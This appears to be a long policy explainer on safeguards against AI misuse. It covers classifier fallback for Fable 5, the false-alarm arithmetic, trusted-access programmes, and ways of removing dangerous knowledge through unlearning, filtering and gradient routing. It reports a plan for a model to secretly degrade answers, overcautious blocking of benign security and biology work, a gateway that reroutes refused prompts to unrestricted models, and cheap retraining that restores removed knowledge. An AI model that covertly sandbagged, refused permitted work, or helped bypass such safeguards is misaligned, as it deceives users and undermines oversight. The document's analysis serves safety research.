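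The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Its launch guide for programmers says Anthropic released the model with fallback "on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity" so that users could have its other abilities sooner. Flagged requests went at first to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user saw a notice. Programmers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves, and in most cases they don't pay for the blocked attempt. CSO reported Anthropic's estimate that fallbacks would occur in fewer than 5% of sessions.

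The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Its tests had indicated that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make biological weapons significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Such people are hard to distinguish from researchers, because legitimate work often involves the same dangerous material. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic could have built a more precise classifier before launch, but it estimated that this would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Other users therefore got access sooner, while the blocking mostly affected biologists.

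### Fifty thousand false alarms

Even a very good classifier will flag mostly harmless requests, because harmful ones are so rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest. (All these figures are invented.) Each day it then flags

- 0.99 × 100 = 99 harmful requests
- 0.005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 50,000 harmless requests

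That is about 505 harmless requests for each harmful one. The classifier could flag no more than about one harmless request in 100,000 for even half of its flags to be right.

A wider safety margin makes the ratio worse. If the developer lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests, and the share of harmless requests it flags doubles to 1%, the service stops 0.9 more harmful requests a day and diverts 50,000 more harmless ones. That is more than 55,000 harmless requests diverted for each additional harmful one stopped, which might be reasonable for preventing a pandemic but would be absurd for preventing a phishing email.

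If the service refuses the 50,000 requests, none of those users gets an answer. If it sends them to a weaker model that does the job equally well nine times out of ten, only 5,000 users are worse off. Many diverted requests are easy, such as a question about a blood test, and the older model was its developer's best generally available model a few months earlier.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that a flagged request is harmful. Diverting it is worthwhile if

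*p* × (help withheld from an attacker) > (1 − *p*) × (value lost to a harmless user)

With the original figures, intervening is justified only if the help withheld from an attacker matters at least 505 times as much as the help a harmless user loses. A refusal withholds all of the model's help from both, while fallback withholds only the difference between the strong model's answer and the weak one's. The developer therefore wants a fallback model that is nearly as good as the strong one at honest work but much worse at attacks. If the gap between the models is the same for honest work and attacks, fallback reduces the attacker's loss and the harmless user's loss by the same proportion, so the case for diverting requests is no better than the case for refusing them.

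### Weaker answers that users don't know about

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also had a third way of handling some requests, which Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. According to a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document, Fable 5 would itself answer requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, but would deliberately make the answers worse without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic.

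AI researchers were furious. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science policy, called it "secret sabotage", and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic joined the criticism. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

Weakening answers secretly has one advantage, which is that attackers may not learn they were caught. When the fallback is visible, they know to reword the request and try again. But if false alarms are anywhere near as common as in the example above, almost everyone who gets a deliberately weakened answer is innocent and has no reason to check it or ask another model. If the subject is medicine or the security of a bank, a bad answer that looks like a good one may do more damage than a refusal. Secret weakening would also make users suspicious of every disappointing answer, even when the model had simply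 made a mistake.

Fallback makes outside testing harder even when it is visible. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model in June because it refused some test prompts or passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. The paper also shows a fallback rate of 100% on one programming test, so a score from that test would measure Opus 4.8.

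### Complaints, and two adjustments

Security specialists immediately complained. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. According to SC Media, the security veteran Matt Suiche found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 diverted his routine incident response work. Anthropic itself classifies both secure coding and incident response as benign.

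Talos, Cisco's threat research group, calls this burden the "safety penalty" and argues that it falls only on defenders, since attackers can choose models that don't refuse. Its main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company's usual cloud model refused the forensic work, which slowed the response while staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. One remedy Talos suggests is for security teams to build their own fallback, a gateway that detects refusals and sends those prompts to an unrestricted model the team controls.

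This argument is strong for log analysis, because blocking it hinders defenders without denying attackers anything they would miss. It is weaker for exploit writing if the strong model is better at it than any model an attacker can download. Talos believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. That would weaken the case for blocking, but it would also mean that defenders lose little by switching models. The complaints are most convincing as an argument that the margin is too wide, but they don't show that Anthropic should provide the abilities beyond it.

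Biologists had even more to complain about because the block covered nearly their whole subject. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes users whose sessions stopped in the middle of a task, and a running joke that the model wouldn't explain how babies are made. Anthropic doesn't dispute much of this, but replies that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that sophisticated attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

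In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe benign uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and gives clinicians more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional research or drug development for now. It wants to serve those users through programmes for verified scientists.

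If the same reduction applied to the invented service, and the classifier still caught as many harmful requests, daily false alarms would fall from 50,000 to 7,500, or 76 for each harmful request caught. Anthropic checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't give the share of such requests it misses. A developer can always get fewer fallbacks by raising the threshold, so the 85% reduction needs to be reported with the miss rate.

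The cyber rules changed with Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2 (*Claude Fable 5.2*). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, any user may now ask that model to find flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Requests to write exploits or find flaws in compiled programs remain blocked. Searching compiled programs for flaws is more often an attacker's technique, since people who maintain a program normally have its source code.

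Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. But because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, the company chose a wider safety margin for it than for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with its own safeguards, so Fable 5.1's classifiers are more likely to trigger. According to Anthropic's support pages, people who work in security should still expect high fallback rates.

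### When the weaker model gets stronger

Fable 5 originally sent flagged biology requests to Opus 4.8. By August it was sending them to Opus 5, which is more capable. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. That may well be true, but confinement requires the fallback to offer little more than an attacker could get elsewhere. A model can be weaker than Fable 5 and still be far ahead of everything outside the company.

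With cyber requests, Anthropic has been more conservative. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 still passes these to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 was already available. Results in the Anthropic system card suggest a good reason for this. They come from tests of Opus 5 and of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards:

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on open-source software in which the model found a flaw | 79.4% | 78.7% |
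| Targets in that test on which the model took full control of the program | 4 | 17 |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, out of 250 trials | 131 (52.4%) | 245 (98.0%) |

The models find flaws equally well but differ greatly in how well they exploit them. Opus 5 would therefore be an excellent fallback for someone who wants a program checked. It is weaker than Mythos 5.1 at writing exploits, but it still succeeds in half of its trials, which makes it dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to break in. (The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, so not all of these exploits would work against real users.) The table also helps explain why Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for flaws. Opus 5 was already allowed to do this and does it equally well, so blocking it on Fable 5.1 would barely hinder attackers.

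Anthropic's classifiers fired on all its tests of cyber ability, and from this it concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and gives no uplift over it. This conclusion is too broad, because the tests all include exploiting a flaw, which the classifiers block. A user who asks only for flaws in source code gets Fable 5.1's full ability. The comparison with Opus 4.8 also shows only that Fable 5.1 adds little danger to what Anthropic already sells. It doesn't show how far Opus 4.8 is ahead of the models Anthropic doesn't control.

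With the best outside model, the invented attacker with 1,000 hours needs 400 hours per intrusion and so completes 2.5 intrusions. If the fallback model also requires 400 hours, diverting the attacker to it gives them nothing new. If the developer upgrades the fallback to a model that requires 250 hours, the attacker completes 4 intrusions, a gain of 1.5, without finding a jailbreak. Even a perfect classifier would not reduce this gain, because the attacker is using the route that the developer provided.

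The obvious protection is to test each proposed fallback model against the best outside alternative, separately for biology and hacking, before sending it any flagged requests. Anthropic's use of different fallback models for the two fields makes sense for this reason. The fallback model also needs its own safeguards, which must apply to diverted requests in the same way as to direct ones. It should refuse requests for ransomware and anything else in the prohibited category. Hardly any honest user needs a weaker answer to a request for ransomware, so the main argument for fallback doesn't apply.

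A developer could also freeze the fallback at a level it has already tested. This is safe for a while, but the frozen model falls further behind with every release, so false alarms hurt honest users more, until fallback is barely better than refusal. Upgrading the fallback would restore quality for honest users but could also help attackers. The developer can avoid this trade-off only by finding or training a model that is strong in general but weak at the abilities attackers want.

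Without such a model, a reasonable limit is that the fallback should be no better at a dangerous task than the best open-weight model. Attackers would then gain nothing from the fallback that they couldn't get by downloading that model. It is unclear whether Opus 4.8 meets this limit. Kimi K2.7 matched Opus 4.8 on the flaws in Amazon's report, but those were few and easy. The limit would also rise whenever a stronger open-weight model was released.

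## Giving fuller access to verified users

Fallback gives a hired penetration tester and a criminal hacker the same weaker answer. Trusted access gives verified users abilities withheld from the public. The developer checks people first and then blocks fewer of their requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) said OpenAI was handling cyber risk with less emphasis on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

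In cybersecurity, the argument for trusted access has four premises:

- Some abilities do more good if defenders have them before attackers do.
- A developer can tell legitimate users from the rest.
- Legitimate users will neither share their access nor let anyone steal it.
- Defenders have time to use the ability before attackers get something equally good.

Giving defenders the model first helps because their repairs last. Once a maintainer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, an attacker who later gets the same model can't use that flaw against them. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

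This reasoning applies better to finding flaws than to exploiting them. Anthropic's public models may already search source code, so verified users mainly gain the ability to write and run exploits, which is also what attackers want most. Defenders need exploits too, since a working one proves that a reported flaw is real and helps show whether a repair holds. But the benefits to defenders and attackers are much closer to equal for exploiting flaws than for finding them, so keeping attackers out matters more.

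### What the programmes check and unlock

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. According to Willison (2026), users verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes, and then meet fewer obstacles in security work. In April, OpenAI began extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse compiled programs. OpenAI offered it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

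By May, OpenAI had three levels of access, which *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares. In its demonstrations, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write an exploit for a published flaw. For a verified user, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but won't help attack a live machine. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group for authorised break-in tests, also prepares the attack on a live machine.

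The user in the demonstration names an address, but nothing in the request shows that they have permission to attack it, so the protection has to come from OpenAI's checks beforehand and its monitoring afterwards. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The highest access level therefore unlocks abilities that the public model largely has already. OpenAI has also restricted the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra, the model it placed at its Critical level in September 2026.

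Anthropic started with far fewer users. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, the company launched the project instead of releasing the model to the public. Partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations, would use the model to search their own and open-source software for flaws. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

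On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had reduced blocks for vetted security staff on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. The company tested the levels by running Claude Opus 5.5 on simulated multi-step attacks. The table combines details from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

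| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Simulated attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Reviewing code, finding flaws in one's own source code, sorting alerts | 0% |
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, validating flaws | 8% |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | 68% |
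| Specialized Access | A few organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems, telecom networks and interbank transfers | 67.6% (no safeguards) |

Red Team Access still blocks some things, such as deploying ransomware, but it blocked nothing in its 50 trials, and the model did as well as it does without safeguards. The results make Anthropic confident that it can share these abilities safely. The results show that the blocks work for people outside the programme and mostly work at the Defense level, but safety at the Red Team level depends almost entirely on admitting the right people. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* lists the requirements for entry to that level as company verification, a phishing-resistant login and controlled credentials.

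Anthropic developed a separate scheme for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government, and announced in August 2026 that it had enrolled the first participants. They get Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research, and all its other safeguards stay in place, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that researchers can now apply for access.

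The head-start argument applies poorly to biology, because nobody can fix people's susceptibility to a pathogen the way a maintainer fixes software. Vaccines come closest, but they take far longer. The better justification for the biology programme is that it restores what the broad block on Fable 5 took away from legitimate researchers. The programme depends even more on identifying users correctly, since a single mistake could do far more harm than a computer break-in.

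### What an identity check can establish

Anthropic had to carry out the complete shutdown of June 2026 because it couldn't verify users' nationality. That is unsurprising for Fable 5, which anyone could use. Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners, but vetting an organisation doesn't reveal the nationality of every employee who logs in. If a developer later needs to know something its original checks didn't cover, it has to check all its users again.

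Nationality and a genuine passport are also poor guides to intent. For break-in tests, the developer needs to know whether the target's owner has agreed, which an ID photo doesn't show. OpenAI acknowledges that broader access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have authorisation. The developer could partly solve this by having the tester first place a code on the target machine, as companies that issue website certificates already require of applicants. This would work for a company's own web server, but not for a copy of someone else's software that the tester has downloaded.

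Passing the check also has to take an attacker more time than the access would save. The hypothetical attacker with 1,000 hours completes 2.5 intrusions using the weaker public model and would complete 5 using an unguarded one, so getting into a programme like Red Team Access is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 500 hours. An attacker with 5,000 hours could spend up to 2,500 of them on getting in, which is more than a year of full-time work and probably enough to set up a small security firm with real clients.

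An attacker may find it easier to steal a verified user's account than to get verified. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant account security, and organisations can attest that their own login system offers the same protection. This makes accounts harder to steal, but it doesn't stop an employee from misusing or selling access. According to an opinion article in War on the Rocks, access to full-strength cyber tools should be verified, logged and auditable, and the design should deal with insiders as well as intruders.

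The number of users matters as much as the quality of the checks. Suppose each organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of letting an attacker use its access, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* organisations does so is

1 − 0.999^*n*

This comes to about 5% for 50 organisations, roughly the size of Glasswing at its launch, and 18% for 200, its size after June. For 10,000 it is almost 100%. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber abilities. Anyone running a programme of that size has to assume that it includes attackers and limit how much they can do before someone notices.

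For that reason, Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days by default. Some customers are exempt until a new system is in place. They will then store the records themselves, and software will check the records for misuse. By default, the customer's own staff will do any human review. They might well catch a colleague misusing the model, but if the customer itself is the attacker, only the automated checks are left to detect it.

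### Who is left out, and who decides

Stricter checks also exclude more legitimate users. Individuals with a record of reporting flaws can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access but not for its Red Team Access, even if they are self-employed testers hired by a local hospital to attack its network. Newcomers have a harder time, because they need a record of finding flaws before they can get tools that would help them build one. People without an institution can get access more easily through OpenAI's ID check, though Willison points out that OpenAI's best tools require a further application.

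Whole countries can be left out too. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, although it said it was working with the government to include foreign partners. A power company outside the United States that wants Specialized Access depends on a review in which a foreign government takes part. Within the United States, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved in the companies' programmes than big technology firms, according to *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

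OpenAI and Anthropic are both deciding who may use the best available means of defence. OpenAI doesn't think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and prefers objective criteria and automated checks. But OpenAI still chooses the criteria, and an automated refusal is no better for the applicant than a manual one if there is no way to appeal. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Until one exists, published criteria and a right of appeal would make these decisions much less arbitrary with little effort.

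Some defenders can benefit without having access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the model into existing security tools. The company's own product, Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2, scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. A small firm gets many of the model's benefits this way, and a thief who takes over its account can use only the scanner, not a model that will attempt whatever they ask.

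### Flaws found and flaws fixed

According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first month. The most encouraging example is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The comparison isn't controlled, since Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but Mozilla could at least send the fixes to its users.

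Open-source software has fared much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. It was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, and some fixes may have gone uncounted. But several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

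The totals in October were much larger. Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that partners had found between April and July, and another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of them were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches, or about 7% of the flaws. ETV Bharat notes that the partners' figures come from only 33 reports, and that organisations sorted their findings differently. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher. This may be right, but if the unreported flaws are repaired at a similar rate, the backlog is also five times larger.

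Outsiders can check only part of this. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. The company does publish a ledger of the open-source flaws it has reported. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined it in September for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. The ledger listed 2,736 of 26,153 findings and marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

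Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are real, because the ledger contains more withdrawn and duplicate reports (247) than fixed ones. That doesn't follow, because most of the reports are still waiting for an answer, and dismissing a bad report takes less time than repairing a real flaw, so the bad ones will be resolved first. His evidence on severity is stronger, because it compares two ratings of the same flaws.

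Over five months, Anthropic moved about 550 findings a month into the ledger. At that rate, the remaining 23,400 would take another three and a half years, although Anthropic can start with the worst and will probably speed up. In June, the company expected many competitors to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, and adds that many systems go without available patches for months or years. A serious flaw takes two weeks on average to repair, so the head start is long enough to repair any particular flaw, but not all of them.

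More access to Mythos wouldn't shorten this queue much. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explains that they were mostly fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually wait for volunteers. Too few people can check and repair software, and a model that finds flaws faster gives them more to do. Attackers can also build exploits from published fixes, so users who are slow to install a fix may be in more danger than before it was published.

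### Differential access and its critics

The broader policy idea behind these programmes is differential access. Researchers coined the term in 2025 and define it in Lawfare as a strategy to tilt the balance of cybersecurity towards defence. Under their proposal, developers would promote low-risk abilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and restrict the most dangerous to a few defenders. Developers would ask which defenders need an ability most and whether they could use it safely, as well as the usual question of how it could be misused.

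Some critics doubt that Mythos has many capabilities worth withholding. Researchers in Fortune (2026) suggested that much of what it can do may already have been possible, and Schneier denies that it finds flaws better than other models. If they are right, trusted access adds paperwork for defenders without keeping much from attackers. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 supports the critics' view about finding flaws, but not about exploiting them.

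Others accept that the ability is new but object to how companies distribute it. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restricting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. The Lawfare article makes a related complaint that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a concrete plan for turning access into better defences at the organisations that need them most. A water utility with no security staff, for example, gains little from permission to use Mythos.

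Anthropic (2026) has since conceded part of this. On 8 October 2026, two days after widening its verification programme, it wrote that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It announced free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers, as well as models, to the people who defend power grids, water systems and transport networks. IAPS would go further and have the US government help defenders use the models, partly because the government has classified threat intelligence that no AI company can see.

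## Removing dangerous abilities from the model itself

Fallback and trusted access leave the dangerous ability in the model and control who can reach it. A developer can also try to build a model that lacks the ability. If that worked, the model would be an ideal fallback, strong in general but weak at what attackers want. It would also be much safer to release with open weights, where classifiers don't help because anyone running the model can omit them.

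### Refusal, suppression and ignorance

Suppose three models all fail to help someone who asks how to make a virus more dangerous. They may fail for different reasons:

- A declining model has learnt the answer, and has also learnt to refuse.
- A suppressed model has learnt the answer too, but its developer later disrupted the processing that leads to it, so the model produces nonsense.
- An ignorant model never learnt the answer, because its training text didn't contain it.

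A user who can only type questions can't reliably tell whether a dangerous ability is absent from a model or only suppressed. Someone who holds the weights can tell by training the model further, because bringing out an ability the model already has takes very little training, while teaching it a new one requires material to learn from.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a test that distinguishes models with suppressed knowledge from models that never learnt it. They took models with suppressed knowledge of biological threats and retrained them on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the knowledge soon came back. Text on unrelated subjects can't have taught it, so it must have been there all along. Models that had never learnt the material didn't improve.

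Removing dangerous knowledge from a model has a chance of surviving retraining, but training the model to suppress that knowledge does not. An attacker can still teach a model what it lacks, but has to find suitable documents, pay for computing and know how to use both. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of its study, argues that suppression is a plausible safeguard only where users reach the model through channels that the developer monitors.

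### Unlearning after training

Researchers first tried to remove knowledge from finished models, which is much cheaper than training new ones. In 2024, Li and colleagues released WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that became the standard test of whether the knowledge had been removed. Its biology questions, written by experts, cover subjects such as virology and the history of bioweapons. They use harmless facts as stand-ins for dangerous ones, so researchers can publish their results.

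The benchmark came with an unlearning method called RMU. RMU adjusts the model so that dangerous text produces internal activations close to a random pattern, while ordinary text produces the same activations as before. The model then does badly on the dangerous subject and about as well as before on everything else.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the benchmark's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

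Unlearning has turned out mostly to suppress dangerous abilities rather than remove them. Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 update that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Unlearning may still be worth using on a model that stays on the developer's servers, but it offers almost no protection once someone else has the weights.

### Leaving the text out

Filtering removes the dangerous text before training starts. The main difficulty is finding it among hundreds of millions of documents without spending a fortune. O'Brien and colleagues did it in stages:

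1. A language model drew up a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 biology documents in the WMDP collection.
2. A simple text search passed every document that didn't contain several of these terms, which was more than 90% of them.
3. A small classifier read the rest and removed those it judged hazardous.

The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and removes everything the search flags. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. On the harder version of the biology test, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and their general knowledge didn't measurably decline.

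The researchers attacked the filtered models by retraining them on the same WMDP biology documents, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best earlier safeguards had. The researchers also added false biology to the training text, hoping that a misinformed model would be even harder to teach. This didn't help, and often raised the models' scores.

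Anthropic published a smaller result in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to chance, while useful abilities stayed about the same. According to an unofficial summary of the paper, the score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. If guessing scores 25%, the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. The unfiltered model had so little of this knowledge that the study can't show how well filtering would work on a strong ability.

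Removing whole documents from the training data is a crude way to remove an ability, because traces of the unwanted material can remain in other documents. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English pages, but the model learned some French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore hid individual tokens from their models and kept the surrounding text. The models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tested the method by filtering out medical content while trying to preserve knowledge of biology.

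The effect of filtering can be measured by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, this was about a thirtieth of the computing used in the original training run when filtering removed whole documents, and less than a seven-thousandth when it removed tokens. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

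A model trained without certain knowledge may still answer questions that require it, and get them wrong. One of these models listed cancer and heart disease among the possible causes of dry lips. Developers who filter training data therefore still have to train the model to refuse, and Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made this easier. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one. They think this is because the filtered model only has to distinguish text that resembles its training data from text that doesn't.

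### Putting knowledge where it can be deleted

Filtering depends on good labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it removed was hazardous. Filtering also produces a single model, so a developer who wants one version for the public and another for virologists has to train twice.

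Gradient routing is meant to avoid both problems. In ordinary training, each passage of text slightly adjusts parameters throughout the model. With gradient routing, the developer reserves some parameters for the dangerous subject, and passages labeled as dangerous adjust only those. The developer switches the reserved parameters off for some of the harmless text, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of the dangerous knowledge.

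Shilov and colleagues used a version of this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Reaching the same general ability took about 5% more computation than ordinary training, but the method tolerates labelling mistakes, because once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the dangerous subject mostly adjusts them too. In a smaller test, which aimed to remove Spanish, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the reserved parameters were deleted, it was only as good at Spanish as if it had trained on 965,000 of those tokens, less than 1% of the total.

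In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each subject its own removable module. One of their models had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering the training data would need a separate run for each. With accurate labels, the method removed about as much ability as filtering did, but it did much better than filtering when half the training data had no labels.

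This would be a real advance for trusted access, because a developer could switch on the virology module for a verified vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. No jailbreak could recover the knowledge in an inactive module. But the module would still be on the developer's servers, so a thief who copied all the weights would get it too. The developer would delete the module before an open-weight release.

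The largest experiment of this kind so far, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), used models of up to 32 billion parameters. But it targeted unwanted behaviours, which may be easier or harder to isolate than knowledge.

A developer can also use an unlearned model to train a fresh one, a process called distillation. The fresh model starts with random parameters and learns to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Since those outputs no longer show the dangerous knowledge, the fresh model has little chance to pick it up, even though the old model still contains it. Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which this worked as well as training only on harmless data, though the fresh models had at most 500 million parameters and the attacks on them ran for only 500 steps. Distillation comes close to removing the knowledge instead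 of just suppressing it, but it requires another round of training.

### The price of retraining

Researchers usually measure resistance by how much text on the removed subject an attacker needs to make the model as good as one trained on unfiltered data. The results vary widely. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting it. The table compares their largest model with the one from Wikipedia.

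| Experiment | Subject removed | Tokens to undo RMU | Tokens to undo filtering | Tokens to undo the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | Biology | 13 million | 85–92 million | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, about 1 billion parameters | Medicine | 0.15 million (on a filtered model) | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

In the medical experiment, the new method multiplied the attacker's work by 20. 2.09 million tokens is about as much text as 15 to 20 books, and 0.10 million is less than one book. The rows show that "resists retraining" means little without the details of the attack. They don't show that filtering works better on Wikipedia, because they differ in subject, data and attack. Glarou and Jaggi assumed an attacker who uses whatever training settings work fastest, and developers should assume the same.

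The computing needed to undo data filtering is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already has suitable data. In their own experiments, which used models that learn from protein sequences instead of English, they removed viral proteins from the training data and then retrained the models on those proteins. Undoing the filtering cost at most about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

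The obstacle for an attacker, if there is one, is getting the data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than these harmless substitutes. An attacker who can assemble it also has less need of the model. The model would still add some capability, because nobody can read and apply 305 million tokens of biology as quickly as a model can.

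Also, only the first person to restore the ability has to pay for it. If one capable person retrains an open-weight model and uploads the result, everyone else gets the ability for free, as they do when somebody posts a jailbreak. A cost of $100, or even $100,000, therefore protects much better against isolated attackers than against a community that shares its work.

### Knowledge from the prompt, and skill without a subject

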